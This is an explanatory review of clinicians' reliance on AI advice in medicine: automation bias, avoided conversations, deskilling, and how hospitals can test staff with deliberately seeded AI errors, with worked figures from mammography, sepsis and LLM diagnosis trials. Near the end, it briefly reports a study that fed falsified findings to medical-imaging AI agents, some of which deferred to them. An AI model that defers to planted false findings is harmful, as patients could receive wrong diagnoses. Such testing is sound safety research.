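# How clinicians use AI advice: automation bias, avoided conversations and outsourced clinical tasks

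## AI advice in clinical care and the ways its use goes wrong

Clinicians now use software that marks suspicious areas on scans, estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, proposes diagnoses and drafts text. Much of this is decision support, which gives a clinician a flag, score, diagnosis or recommendation about a particular patient. The clinician usually still makes the decision and is responsible for it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output. Patients' safety then depends on the reviewer as well as the software, and decades of research on automation give reason to doubt that people review machines' output consistently.

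### Where AI enters one patient's care

Mrs Pryce, an invented patient, is 82 and has heart failure. She arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a radiographer takes a chest X-ray. Image-analysis software draws a box around a shadow at the base of her right lung and labels it probable pneumonia. The electronic record system uses her pulse, temperature and blood results to calculate a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sends an alert if the score passes a set threshold.

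The junior doctor types a summary of the case into a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text. It returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses: pneumonia, worsening heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. The next morning, another LLM, built into the record system, drafts a message to Mrs Pryce's daughter, who lives abroad, saying that her mother has a chest infection, is on antibiotics and should be home within days. A doctor glances over the draft and sends it.

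Clinicians share work with these tools in different ways. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, distinguishes AI that assists or acts as a second reader, AI that sorts patients or allocates cases, and AI that proposes an output for a human to verify. The box on the X-ray is a second reading, the sepsis alert sorts patients, and the message to the daughter is a proposed output that still needs a signature. Of the 140 studies, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and only 11 concerned administrative work and documentation.

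### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. Suppose software labels a shadow on Mrs Pryce's X-ray as pneumonia, but the shadow is an old scar and she has a clot in her lung. Her swollen left calf should make the team suspect a clot, but they accept the label, start antibiotics and give the calf no further thought. Acting on a wrong recommendation in this way is a commission error. The team also misses a small nodule in her other lung because the software did not flag it, which is an omission error.

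Over-reliance means following wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, as the junior doctor would have done by dismissing an LLM's list that put the clot first. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. A doctor who accepts all of the software's advice never under-relies but over-relies whenever the software is wrong, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that a doctor is using the software well.

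Automation bias is a tendency, while over-reliance happens in a particular case, and one can occur without the other. If a doctor had already settled on pneumonia before opening an X-ray wrongly labelled as pneumonia, the diagnosis would match the label, but the label would not have caused the error. Goddard (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, therefore treats the "negative consultation", in which a clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, as the clearest measure of the bias.

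### Origins in aviation and early computer aids

The idea of automation bias took shape in research on pilots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, recounts that autopilots did not end crashes, partly because crews grew complacent and imperfect guidance impaired their decisions. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their definition already distinguished omission errors from commission errors. Results from early experiments differed on which was more common. Goddard cites two studies in which commission errors outnumbered omission errors, and a 1997 aviation study with omission errors at 55% and no commission errors.

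Proposals for computer-aided diagnosis date from the 1950s. Machines that print an interpretation on an electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, gave researchers an early chance to observe how doctors respond to wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* describes one study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

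*Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (published online in 2011 and usually cited as 2012), brought these lines of research together for healthcare. They retrieved 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. Most of the research showed that decision support improved performance overall, but researchers had often not looked for the new errors it introduced. Heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure made the bias worse, as did users trusting the system more than their own judgement.

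Goddard's thesis estimates how much wrong advice raises the risk of error by pooling four healthcare experiments, three on computer-read ECGs and one on nurses checking drug-infusion orders. Participants who received wrong advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases, against 172 of 407 for those working without advice. The pooled estimate was a 26% higher risk of error (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Both groups erred often, so the tasks were hard, and many of the errors that followed wrong advice would have happened without it. Four other studies counted negative consultations, in which a user changes a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the tool, and found them in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used an information system, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. The evidence is thin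 and the software was old, but the studies established that a tool can improve average accuracy while causing errors that its users would not otherwise have made.

### How good diagnostic AI is in late 2026

On written cases, the best LLM-based systems now diagnose more accurately than the physicians researchers have tested against them. The most thorough comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), in which a Harvard-led team compared OpenAI's o1-preview with baselines from hundreds of physicians. On 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time, and its first suggestion was correct 52% of the time. The team also used five vignettes, or written patient cases, to test decisions about what to do next. The model's median score was 89%,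 compared with 34% for physicians using conventional reference tools.

Brodeur and colleagues then tested o1, the successor to o1-preview, on the real records of 76 randomly selected emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. They gave it the text available at three points in each patient's stay. Two attending physicians diagnosed the same cases. Two others graded all the diagnoses without being told which came from an AI, and could almost never tell. The figures below are the shares of cases in which the answer included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

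| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when the least information was available, and by admission the better physician had almost caught up. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told Michigan Public in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Brodeur and colleagues are more guarded in the paper. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because decisions there often depend more on urgency and immediate treatment than on the final diagnosis. In a separate set of teaching cases, they found no significant advantage on "cannot-miss" diagnoses.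 The model also worked from text alone, so it could take Mrs Pryce's swollen calf into account only if somebody had examined her leg and written down the finding.

Both models are also old. OpenAI released them in September and December 2024, according to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a newer study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which had to work through each case step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of that work, describes the test. The doctor or AI system begins with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask questions or order tests. A separate model, which holds the full case file, releases only the findings requested. MAI-DxO has one LLM play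 five members of a medical panel, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who vetoes expensive tests of little value.

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that Microsoft's published system, MAI-DxO, reached the correct diagnosis in 83% of cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. The more than 300 cases were "highly unusual and confusing", according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), and in a hospital a generalist would have called a specialist, so the 36% figure does not show how often doctors are wrong in ordinary practice. MAI-DxO also scored 80% on a separate set of emergency cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Its effect on patients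 is unknown, and Microsoft plans a hospital study.

Narrower tools range from very good to poor. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of the clinical evidence, describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The review also describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mrs Pryce's doctors may have both good and poor software open on the same screen and be unable to tell which is which by looking.

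### Why accurate advice is hard to supervise

If a system is right more often than the clinician, deferring to it is usually the correct choice. Oversight then helps only under a condition that simple arithmetic makes plain. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *a* the share of wrong advice that the clinician spots and corrects, and *b* the share of right advice that the clinician mistakenly replaces with something wrong. Compared with accepting everything, the clinician's review changes accuracy by

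(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*.

A hypothetical careful doctor corrects 60% of a system's errors and mistakenly overrides only 4% of its good advice, where an override is a recorded decision to go against the system's recommendation. If the system is right 80% of the time, the doctor's review raises accuracy to almost 89%. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same review lowers accuracy slightly, to about 94%, because there are so few errors to correct that the mistaken overrides outnumber the corrections.

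The sum leaves out severity. One clot treated as pneumonia can matter more than several needless overrides, so a hospital may sensibly accept a small loss of average accuracy to catch the dangerous mistakes. The sum also treats the doctor's vigilance as fixed, but research on automation suggests that it varies. AHRQ describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, as a particular risk when those systems are highly reliable, because reviewers who almost never see an error stop looking for one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch mistakes when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift. It also reports that automation bias seems strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Goddard found experiments in which people performed better with less reliable systems because they stayed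 alert.

Better software can therefore reduce the total number of errors while making each remaining error more likely to reach the patient, though this is no reason to want a worse system. A clinician's signature under the advice is weak evidence that anyone has checked it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) name both the benefit and the problem in the title of their paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

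### Trust, conversation and delegation

Clinicians can go wrong by trusting AI advice too much or too little, but they can also let AI-drafted text replace a conversation, as happened with the message to Mrs Pryce's daughter. Even if the infection had been real and every sentence accurate, the message took the place of a phone call in which the daughter might have asked whether her mother was dying. Mrs Pryce's heart is failing, and someone ought to have a serious-illness conversation with her, a structured talk about prognosis, values and the care she wants. Doctors already put off such talks, and a fluent draft makes that easier. The temptation to avoid a conversation grows if Mrs Pryce becomes too ill to decide. Her daughter would then decide for her as her surrogate, but the team could get an answer from a preference predictor, a model that estimates what treatment an incapacitated patient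 would choose, before anyone had phoned the daughter.

Outsourcing clinical tasks to AI is a separate problem. Taking the history, examining the patient, forming a first opinion and working out what to tell the family are core clinical tasks, and a doctor can hand over much of this work to software that does it well. The loss of skill may show only later. Clinicians can lose an ability through disuse (deskilling), and trainees can fail to acquire it because AI did the task from the start (never-skilling). Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, *Newsweek*).

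More accurate software reduces the harm from trusting it too much, but it does little about the conversations clinicians avoid and probably makes outsourcing clinical tasks more attractive. High scores can even obscure the differences between these problems. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* notes that the management questions on which o1-preview beat physicians included how to approach goals of care and end-of-life conversations. However, the graders were marking written answers about invented or past cases, with no patient present.

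Researchers have run many experiments on clinicians' misplaced trust in AI, partly because it is easy to test. They can plant a deliberate error in the AI's advice and count within an afternoon how many clinicians catch it. Avoided conversations and fading skills are harder to study, because an avoided conversation leaves little trace in the record and a fading skill may take months to show. Strong and colleagues found that studies of clinicians working with AI mostly measured short-term task performance and seldom followed what happened to patients. As a result, there is far less direct evidence about avoidance and outsourcing than about wrong diagnoses.

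## Testing how clinicians respond to AI advice

A hospital can measure how its own clinicians respond to a tool's advice before it starts using the tool. Suppose Mrs Pryce's hospital is considering the software that labels shadows on chest X-rays. The testers collect old X-rays whose diagnoses have since become certain. They ask doctors to read each one, then show them the software's label and ask for a final answer. Some of the labels are seeded errors, which the testers have made wrong on purpose. Comparing the two answers shows how often the label led doctors to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one.

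### Choosing the cases and the errors

Each test case needs a correct answer that the testers can defend. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used two years of follow-up to decide whether each woman had cancer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) relied on agreement among three to five existing reports on each set of X-rays.

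The cases also have to be hard enough. Goddard gave 26 general practitioners (GPs) 20 written prescribing cases each, all of medium or high difficulty. In easy cases, the GPs would have spotted the bad advice at once and might have grown suspicious of the rest of the advice.

Testers should prepare a right and a wrong AI label for every case and choose at random which one each doctor sees. If the wrong labels always go to the same cases, and those happen to be the hardest X-rays, doctors will do badly on them with or without the label, and the testers will wrongly blame the advice. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues (2024), in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, used this random assignment with nine chest X-ray cases and 34 medical students. The wrong labels named plausible findings that were not on the X-ray.

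Testers can write the AI's errors themselves, as Lyell and colleagues did, or use a real model's errors. Writing them lets testers control their number and type, so they can include missing flags as well as false ones and measure omission errors. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Rainey and colleagues used a model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in their study. Errors like these are realistic, but testers can't control how many of each type the model makes.

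Most testers make the advice wrong far more often than a good tool would, so that each doctor meets enough errors in a manageable number of cases. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a doctor must read 120 cases to meet six errors, but at an error rate of 30%, 20 cases are enough. With 20 doctors and six errors each, a test yields 120 responses to wrong advice, which is enough to estimate an over-reliance rate near 50% to within about nine percentage points either way. The true margin is somewhat wider, because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. Goddard set the error rate at 30% because an aviation study had suggested that people become alert to bad advice once a system is right less than 70% of the time.

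What testers tell participants also matters. Lyell and colleagues warned the students in their study that the software had occasionally been wrong and that they should always double-check it. If a hospital doesn't plan to give its staff this warning, it should leave it out of the test. Otherwise, participants will use the software more carefully than staff will in practice.

### Written cases or a simulated ward

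Vignettes are cheap, clinicians can answer them online, and every participant sees identical information. But vignettes leave out most of what surrounds a decision on a ward. Lyell and colleagues argue that a simulation needs only the essentials of the task, provided that clinicians have the information and tools they would expect at work. The students in their study read a short description of each patient and could zoom in on the X-ray and adjust its contrast, as they would in a hospital viewer.

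A physical simulation can capture more of how clinicians respond to AI advice. Intensive care doctors treating sepsis must decide how much fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a project on assuring the safety of AI advice about this treatment. To study what doctors do with such advice, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, placed 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher.

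Each physician saw six patients. For each one, they examined the mannequin and the chart, prescribed doses for the next hour, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's. The physicians prescribed again and said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, but the first was always safe, to establish some trust.

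No one knows the ideal doses for a particular patient with sepsis, so the researchers defined unsafe advice as extreme under- or overdosing. They then tested the cases on other doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that these doctors' ratings matched the intended safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, so it isn't comparable with the 29%. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that both figures for unsafe advice may be higher than they would be in practice, because extreme doses are easier to notice than moderately wrong ones.

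The mock ward also produced findings that a written case could not. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, and two junior doctors gave in and accepted the unsafe dose. Eye-tracking glasses showed that physicians looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe but did not go back to the chart or the monitor to check it.

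The simulation took about an hour of each physician's time and produced 76 responses to unsafe advice. The glasses recorded usable data for only 19 of the 38 physicians. The physicians were under no time pressure and had no other patients to attend to. A hospital will usually do best to start with vignettes and reserve simulation for tools whose errors could kill quickly, or whose use depends on what team members say to one another at the bedside.

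### Whether to include unaided work

To judge whether a tool helps, testers need to know how well clinicians do without it. Recording clinicians' judgements before showing them the advice provides this baseline with little extra effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which recorded a judgement before showing the advice.

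This baseline has weaknesses. A doctor who looks at an X-ray twice may do better the second time even without advice. Committing to an answer first may also change how the doctor treats the advice. If the live tool will show its label as soon as the X-ray opens, at least part of the test should do the same. The first judgement must also be based on the same evidence as the last. Lyell and colleagues asked the students for a provisional diagnosis before they had seen the X-ray, so either the X-ray or the label could have changed their minds.

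One study gave each student three cases with right advice, three with wrong advice and three with none, so a third of the answers can't be used to see how people handle advice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues instead had radiologists read the same mammograms twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. This doubles the work, and because the AI reading always came second, any benefit from practice or memory would be credited to the AI.

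A second baseline is the AI alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing results with the human alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), critical care physicians who saw a model's simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of difficult decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by following every recommendation. This baseline shows that the physicians did better than the AI, but only a comparison with unaided work can establish whether they gained from its advice.

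### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

The first judgement, the advice and the final judgement can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis set them out in a table like the one below. The counts below are invented and cover 200 answers, 140 with right advice and 60 with wrong advice.

| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Meaning | Invented count |
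|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | No visible effect | 88 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance (rare) | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected a mistake | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted wrong advice | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance after a right first answer | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The clinician found the answer despite the advice | 1 |
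| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance, though perhaps not caused by the advice | 20 |

Three measures follow from the counts:

- Over-reliance rate: wrong final judgements as a share of all cases with wrong advice. Here it is 35 out of 60, or 58%.
- Under-reliance rate: wrong final judgements as a share of all cases with right advice. Here it is 22 out of 140, or 16%.
- Net change in accuracy: answers that went from wrong to right, minus answers that went from right to wrong, as a share of all cases. Here it is 31 minus 17, out of 200, or a gain of 7 percentage points.

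The over-reliance rate can include wrong answers that do not show reliance on the AI. In 20 of the 35 cases, the doctor was wrong before seeing the label, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that testers cannot infer reliance when the first judgement already agrees with the advice. If a question has more than two possible answers, a doctor can also reject the wrong advice and give a different wrong answer. That is not over-reliance, so testers should record which wrong answer the doctor gave.

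Researchers therefore often add two narrower measures that leave such cases out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas, which in plain words are:

relative AI reliance = mistakes corrected by right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

In the invented example, these come to 30 out of 50 (60%) and 24 out of 39 (62%). A doctor who used the advice perfectly would score 100% on both, while one who always accepted the label would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

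Testers should report how often clinicians accept wrong advice separately from how often they reject correct advice, because a combined score can improve when only one of them does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

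A net change can also hide both improvements and new errors. In Goddard's experiment, GPs chose the right prescription in 50.4% of 520 cases before the advice and 58.3% after it. The advice improved the prescription in 13.1% of cases (about 68) and worsened it in 5.2% (about 27). The 5.2% looks small partly because it is a share of all 520 cases, only 156 of which came with wrong advice. If all 27 worsened prescriptions were among those 156, wrong advice worsened about one in six.

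The testers must also check that participants saw the advice. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) ran a similar test on AI agents instead of clinicians. One agent appeared to defer to false findings in 20% of cases, but in almost half of the cases it had never opened the finding. In the cases where it had opened the finding, the rate was 37.5%. Similarly, a doctor who never clicks on the label should not be counted as having resisted it. A questionnaire about trust cannot replace these counts, since Raees and Papangelis found that people may report high trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

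### Expected accuracy and the break-even point

The error rate in a test is artificial, so the overall accuracy in the test does not predict accuracy in practice. But the testers can measure accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice, then combine the two for any error rate they like. If *p* is the share of cases in which the advice is right,

expected accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the advice is wrong).

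Call the accuracy with right advice *R*, the accuracy with wrong advice *W* and the accuracy of unaided work *U*. AI help breaks even when the expected accuracy equals *U*:

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W* = *U*

*p* × (*R* − *W*) = *U* − *W*

*p* = (*U* − *W*) ÷ (*R* − *W*)

Clinicians are more accurate on average with the tool than alone when its advice is right more often than this, and less accurate when it is right less often. The formula applies when *U* lies between *W* and *R*. If clinicians do better alone than with right advice, no tool of this kind can help them.

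Lyell and colleagues measured all three quantities needed to calculate the break-even point, so none has to be assumed. The students made the right diagnosis in 60% of cases alone, 81% with right advice and 49% with wrong advice. The break-even point is therefore (60 − 49) ÷ (81 − 49), or about 0.34, so software that was right in only half of cases would have raised their average. However, each percentage is based on about 100 answers. By a rough calculation, the 11-point loss from wrong advice has a margin of error of 14 points either way, so the break-even point is very uncertain.

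The value of *p* has to come from the hospital's own patients. The model that Rainey and colleagues used had good laboratory results but was right on only 57% of X-rays from a working hospital.

### The mammography experiment worked through

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment that deliberately included wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the system credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

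RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the group sizes as 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced readers. The last group had more than 15 years of experience on average. For the inexperienced readers, the expected accuracy at *p* = 0.70 is

0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8% = 61.7%.

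The table repeats the calculation for each group. The first two columns of percentages are measured. *p* = 0.70 matches the 40 mammograms in the main part of the experiment, while *p* = 0.95 is assumed for a better tool. The unaided accuracy of 70% is also assumed, because Dratsch and colleagues report no readings without AI.

| Readers | Right advice (measured) | Wrong advice (measured) | Expected at *p* = 0.70 | Expected at *p* = 0.95 (assumed) | Break-even *p* if unaided accuracy is 70% (assumed) |
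|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% | 0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% | 0.80 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% | 0.67 |

On these assumptions, a tool that is right 70% of the time would lower the inexperienced readers' accuracy by about eight percentage points, and one that is right 95% of the time would raise it by about seven. The very experienced readers seem to gain from a much weaker tool, largely because the calculation assumes the same unaided accuracy for everyone. If they would score 80% alone, which is also an assumption, their break-even point rises to 94%. If the inexperienced readers would score only 60% alone, theirs falls to 67%. Whether the tool is worth having therefore depends on readers' unaided accuracy, which nobody measured, and a hospital running its own test should measure it.

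Without unaided readings, it is also impossible to tell how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Inexperienced readers were 60 points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, but that gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. Among Lyell and colleagues' students, the same gap was 32 points, of which 21 came from the help of right advice. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to classify than the other 28. Some of the 60-point gap does reflect readers following the system, because when the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced readers' answers leaned towards it more strongly than the other two groups' did.

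### From the test to real patients

In the main part of the mammography experiment, three suggestions in ten were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave their radiologists equal numbers of cancers and healthy breasts, whereas real screening finds a few cancers in every thousand women. Such frequent errors and cancers may keep readers unusually alert, which would make over-reliance look rarer than it is. But participants may also take less care because their mistakes harm no patients, which would make over-reliance look more common. A seeded-error test cannot show which effect is stronger.

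The break-even formula also leaves out complacency, because it treats *R* and *W* as fixed while *p* changes. Suppose that with a tool that is right 95% of the time, the inexperienced readers' accuracy with wrong advice fell from 19.8% to 10%, an assumed figure. Their expected accuracy would fall only from 76.7% to 76.2%, but they would catch about half as many of the tool's errors. A hospital worried about rare and dangerous mistakes should therefore look at *W*, and at which errors it covers, before the average.

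Seeded-error tests also leave out the patient's outcome, although they can measure the decision and the intended treatment. Lyell and colleagues describe a chain from using the software to the information it gives, a decision, a change in treatment and finally a better outcome. In mammography, a wrong BI-RADS category may send a healthy woman for a biopsy, leave a cancer in place or make no difference to the patient's care, and the percentage of correct categories does not show which of these happened. Researchers also need to measure live use to learn how doctors respond to the AI's label after six months of finding it correct, because a test that lasts an afternoon cannot show this.

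## When clinicians follow wrong advice

Most of what researchers know about over-reliance comes from short experiments with deliberately inserted errors. Until recently they mainly involved software that reads images or checks prescriptions, but some now involve doctors who consult an LLM.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's answers

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or rely on conventional references. Half the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in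 the recommendations for three of the vignettes. The errors were subtle, but the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to spot them, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

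These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Three of the vignettes contained no planted error, and if both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group may never have seen an error.

GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians might still miss them. The same team has since used three seeded errors in six vignettes with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Sánchez points out that the first trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because it had no untrained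 group.

### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. Both groups had advice from the same model, differing only in whether it contained planted errors. A misleading letter from a colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. If so, the physicians reasoned from a false statement rather than deferring to ChatGPT because it was a machine, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for what happened.

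In *Do as AI say*, an experiment from before doctors had LLMs, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) sent eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with written findings and a diagnosis, which were right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both as performing as well as experts.

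The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses they were shown, and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct answer, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong, so the true error rates may have been higher.

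Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI system, but they followed it about as often. So a hospital can't assume that staff who say they distrust AI will catch its errors.

These results favour Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but they do not rule out a modest effect of the AI label. If the radiologists were evenly divided between the labels, there were about 138 responses to wrong advice under each. By a rough calculation, a comparison of that size has a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of five or ten points. It also had no unaided group, so it could not measure how much harm the wrong advice did under either label. And because the text was identical, the experiment tested only the name attached to the advice, not other differences between an LLM and a colleague, such as the LLM's fluent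 answers on demand for every patient.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign clinicians to work unaided, with advice labelled as a colleague's, or with the same advice labelled as an AI system's. Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 70% of cases unaided, 55% with wrong advice labelled as a colleague's, and 45% with the same wrong advice labelled as an AI system's. Wrong information in general would then account for 15 points of the 25-point drop, and the belief that it came from an AI system for the other 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the labels, researchers would need about 390 responses to wrong advice under each label, or at least 130 doctors per label if each doctor sees three errors. Another group could question an LLM set up to give the same wrong advice, which would show whether conversation makes the errors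 more or less convincing.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment with intensive care doctors, compared a baseline with three other conditions: information from peers, an AI suggestion, and an AI suggestion with an explanation. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) recorded the decisions of 372 Danish primary care physicians before and after they received a diagnostic signal. They compared AI with an equally accurate established tool, so accuracy gave physicians no reason to prefer either one.

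The dispute affects which remedy makes sense. If wrong advice is equally damaging whether it comes from AI or a person, staff need practice in checking all advice, and special warnings about AI will add little. AI does carry an extra risk, because it can repeat the same error across thousands of patients.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Software can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied such omission errors in ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read them again with Lunit, a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed the cancer in 14 and marked something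 harmless in another 14.

The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) on the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Because the same people read the same images with and without AI, this comparison comes closer to measuring the harm from wrong advice than a comparison between right and wrong advice does.

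The reading with AI always came second, which complicates the result. Readers also became better at clearing healthy women. They correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21%. Overall, they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they would have if they had simply become less willing to call women back for further tests.

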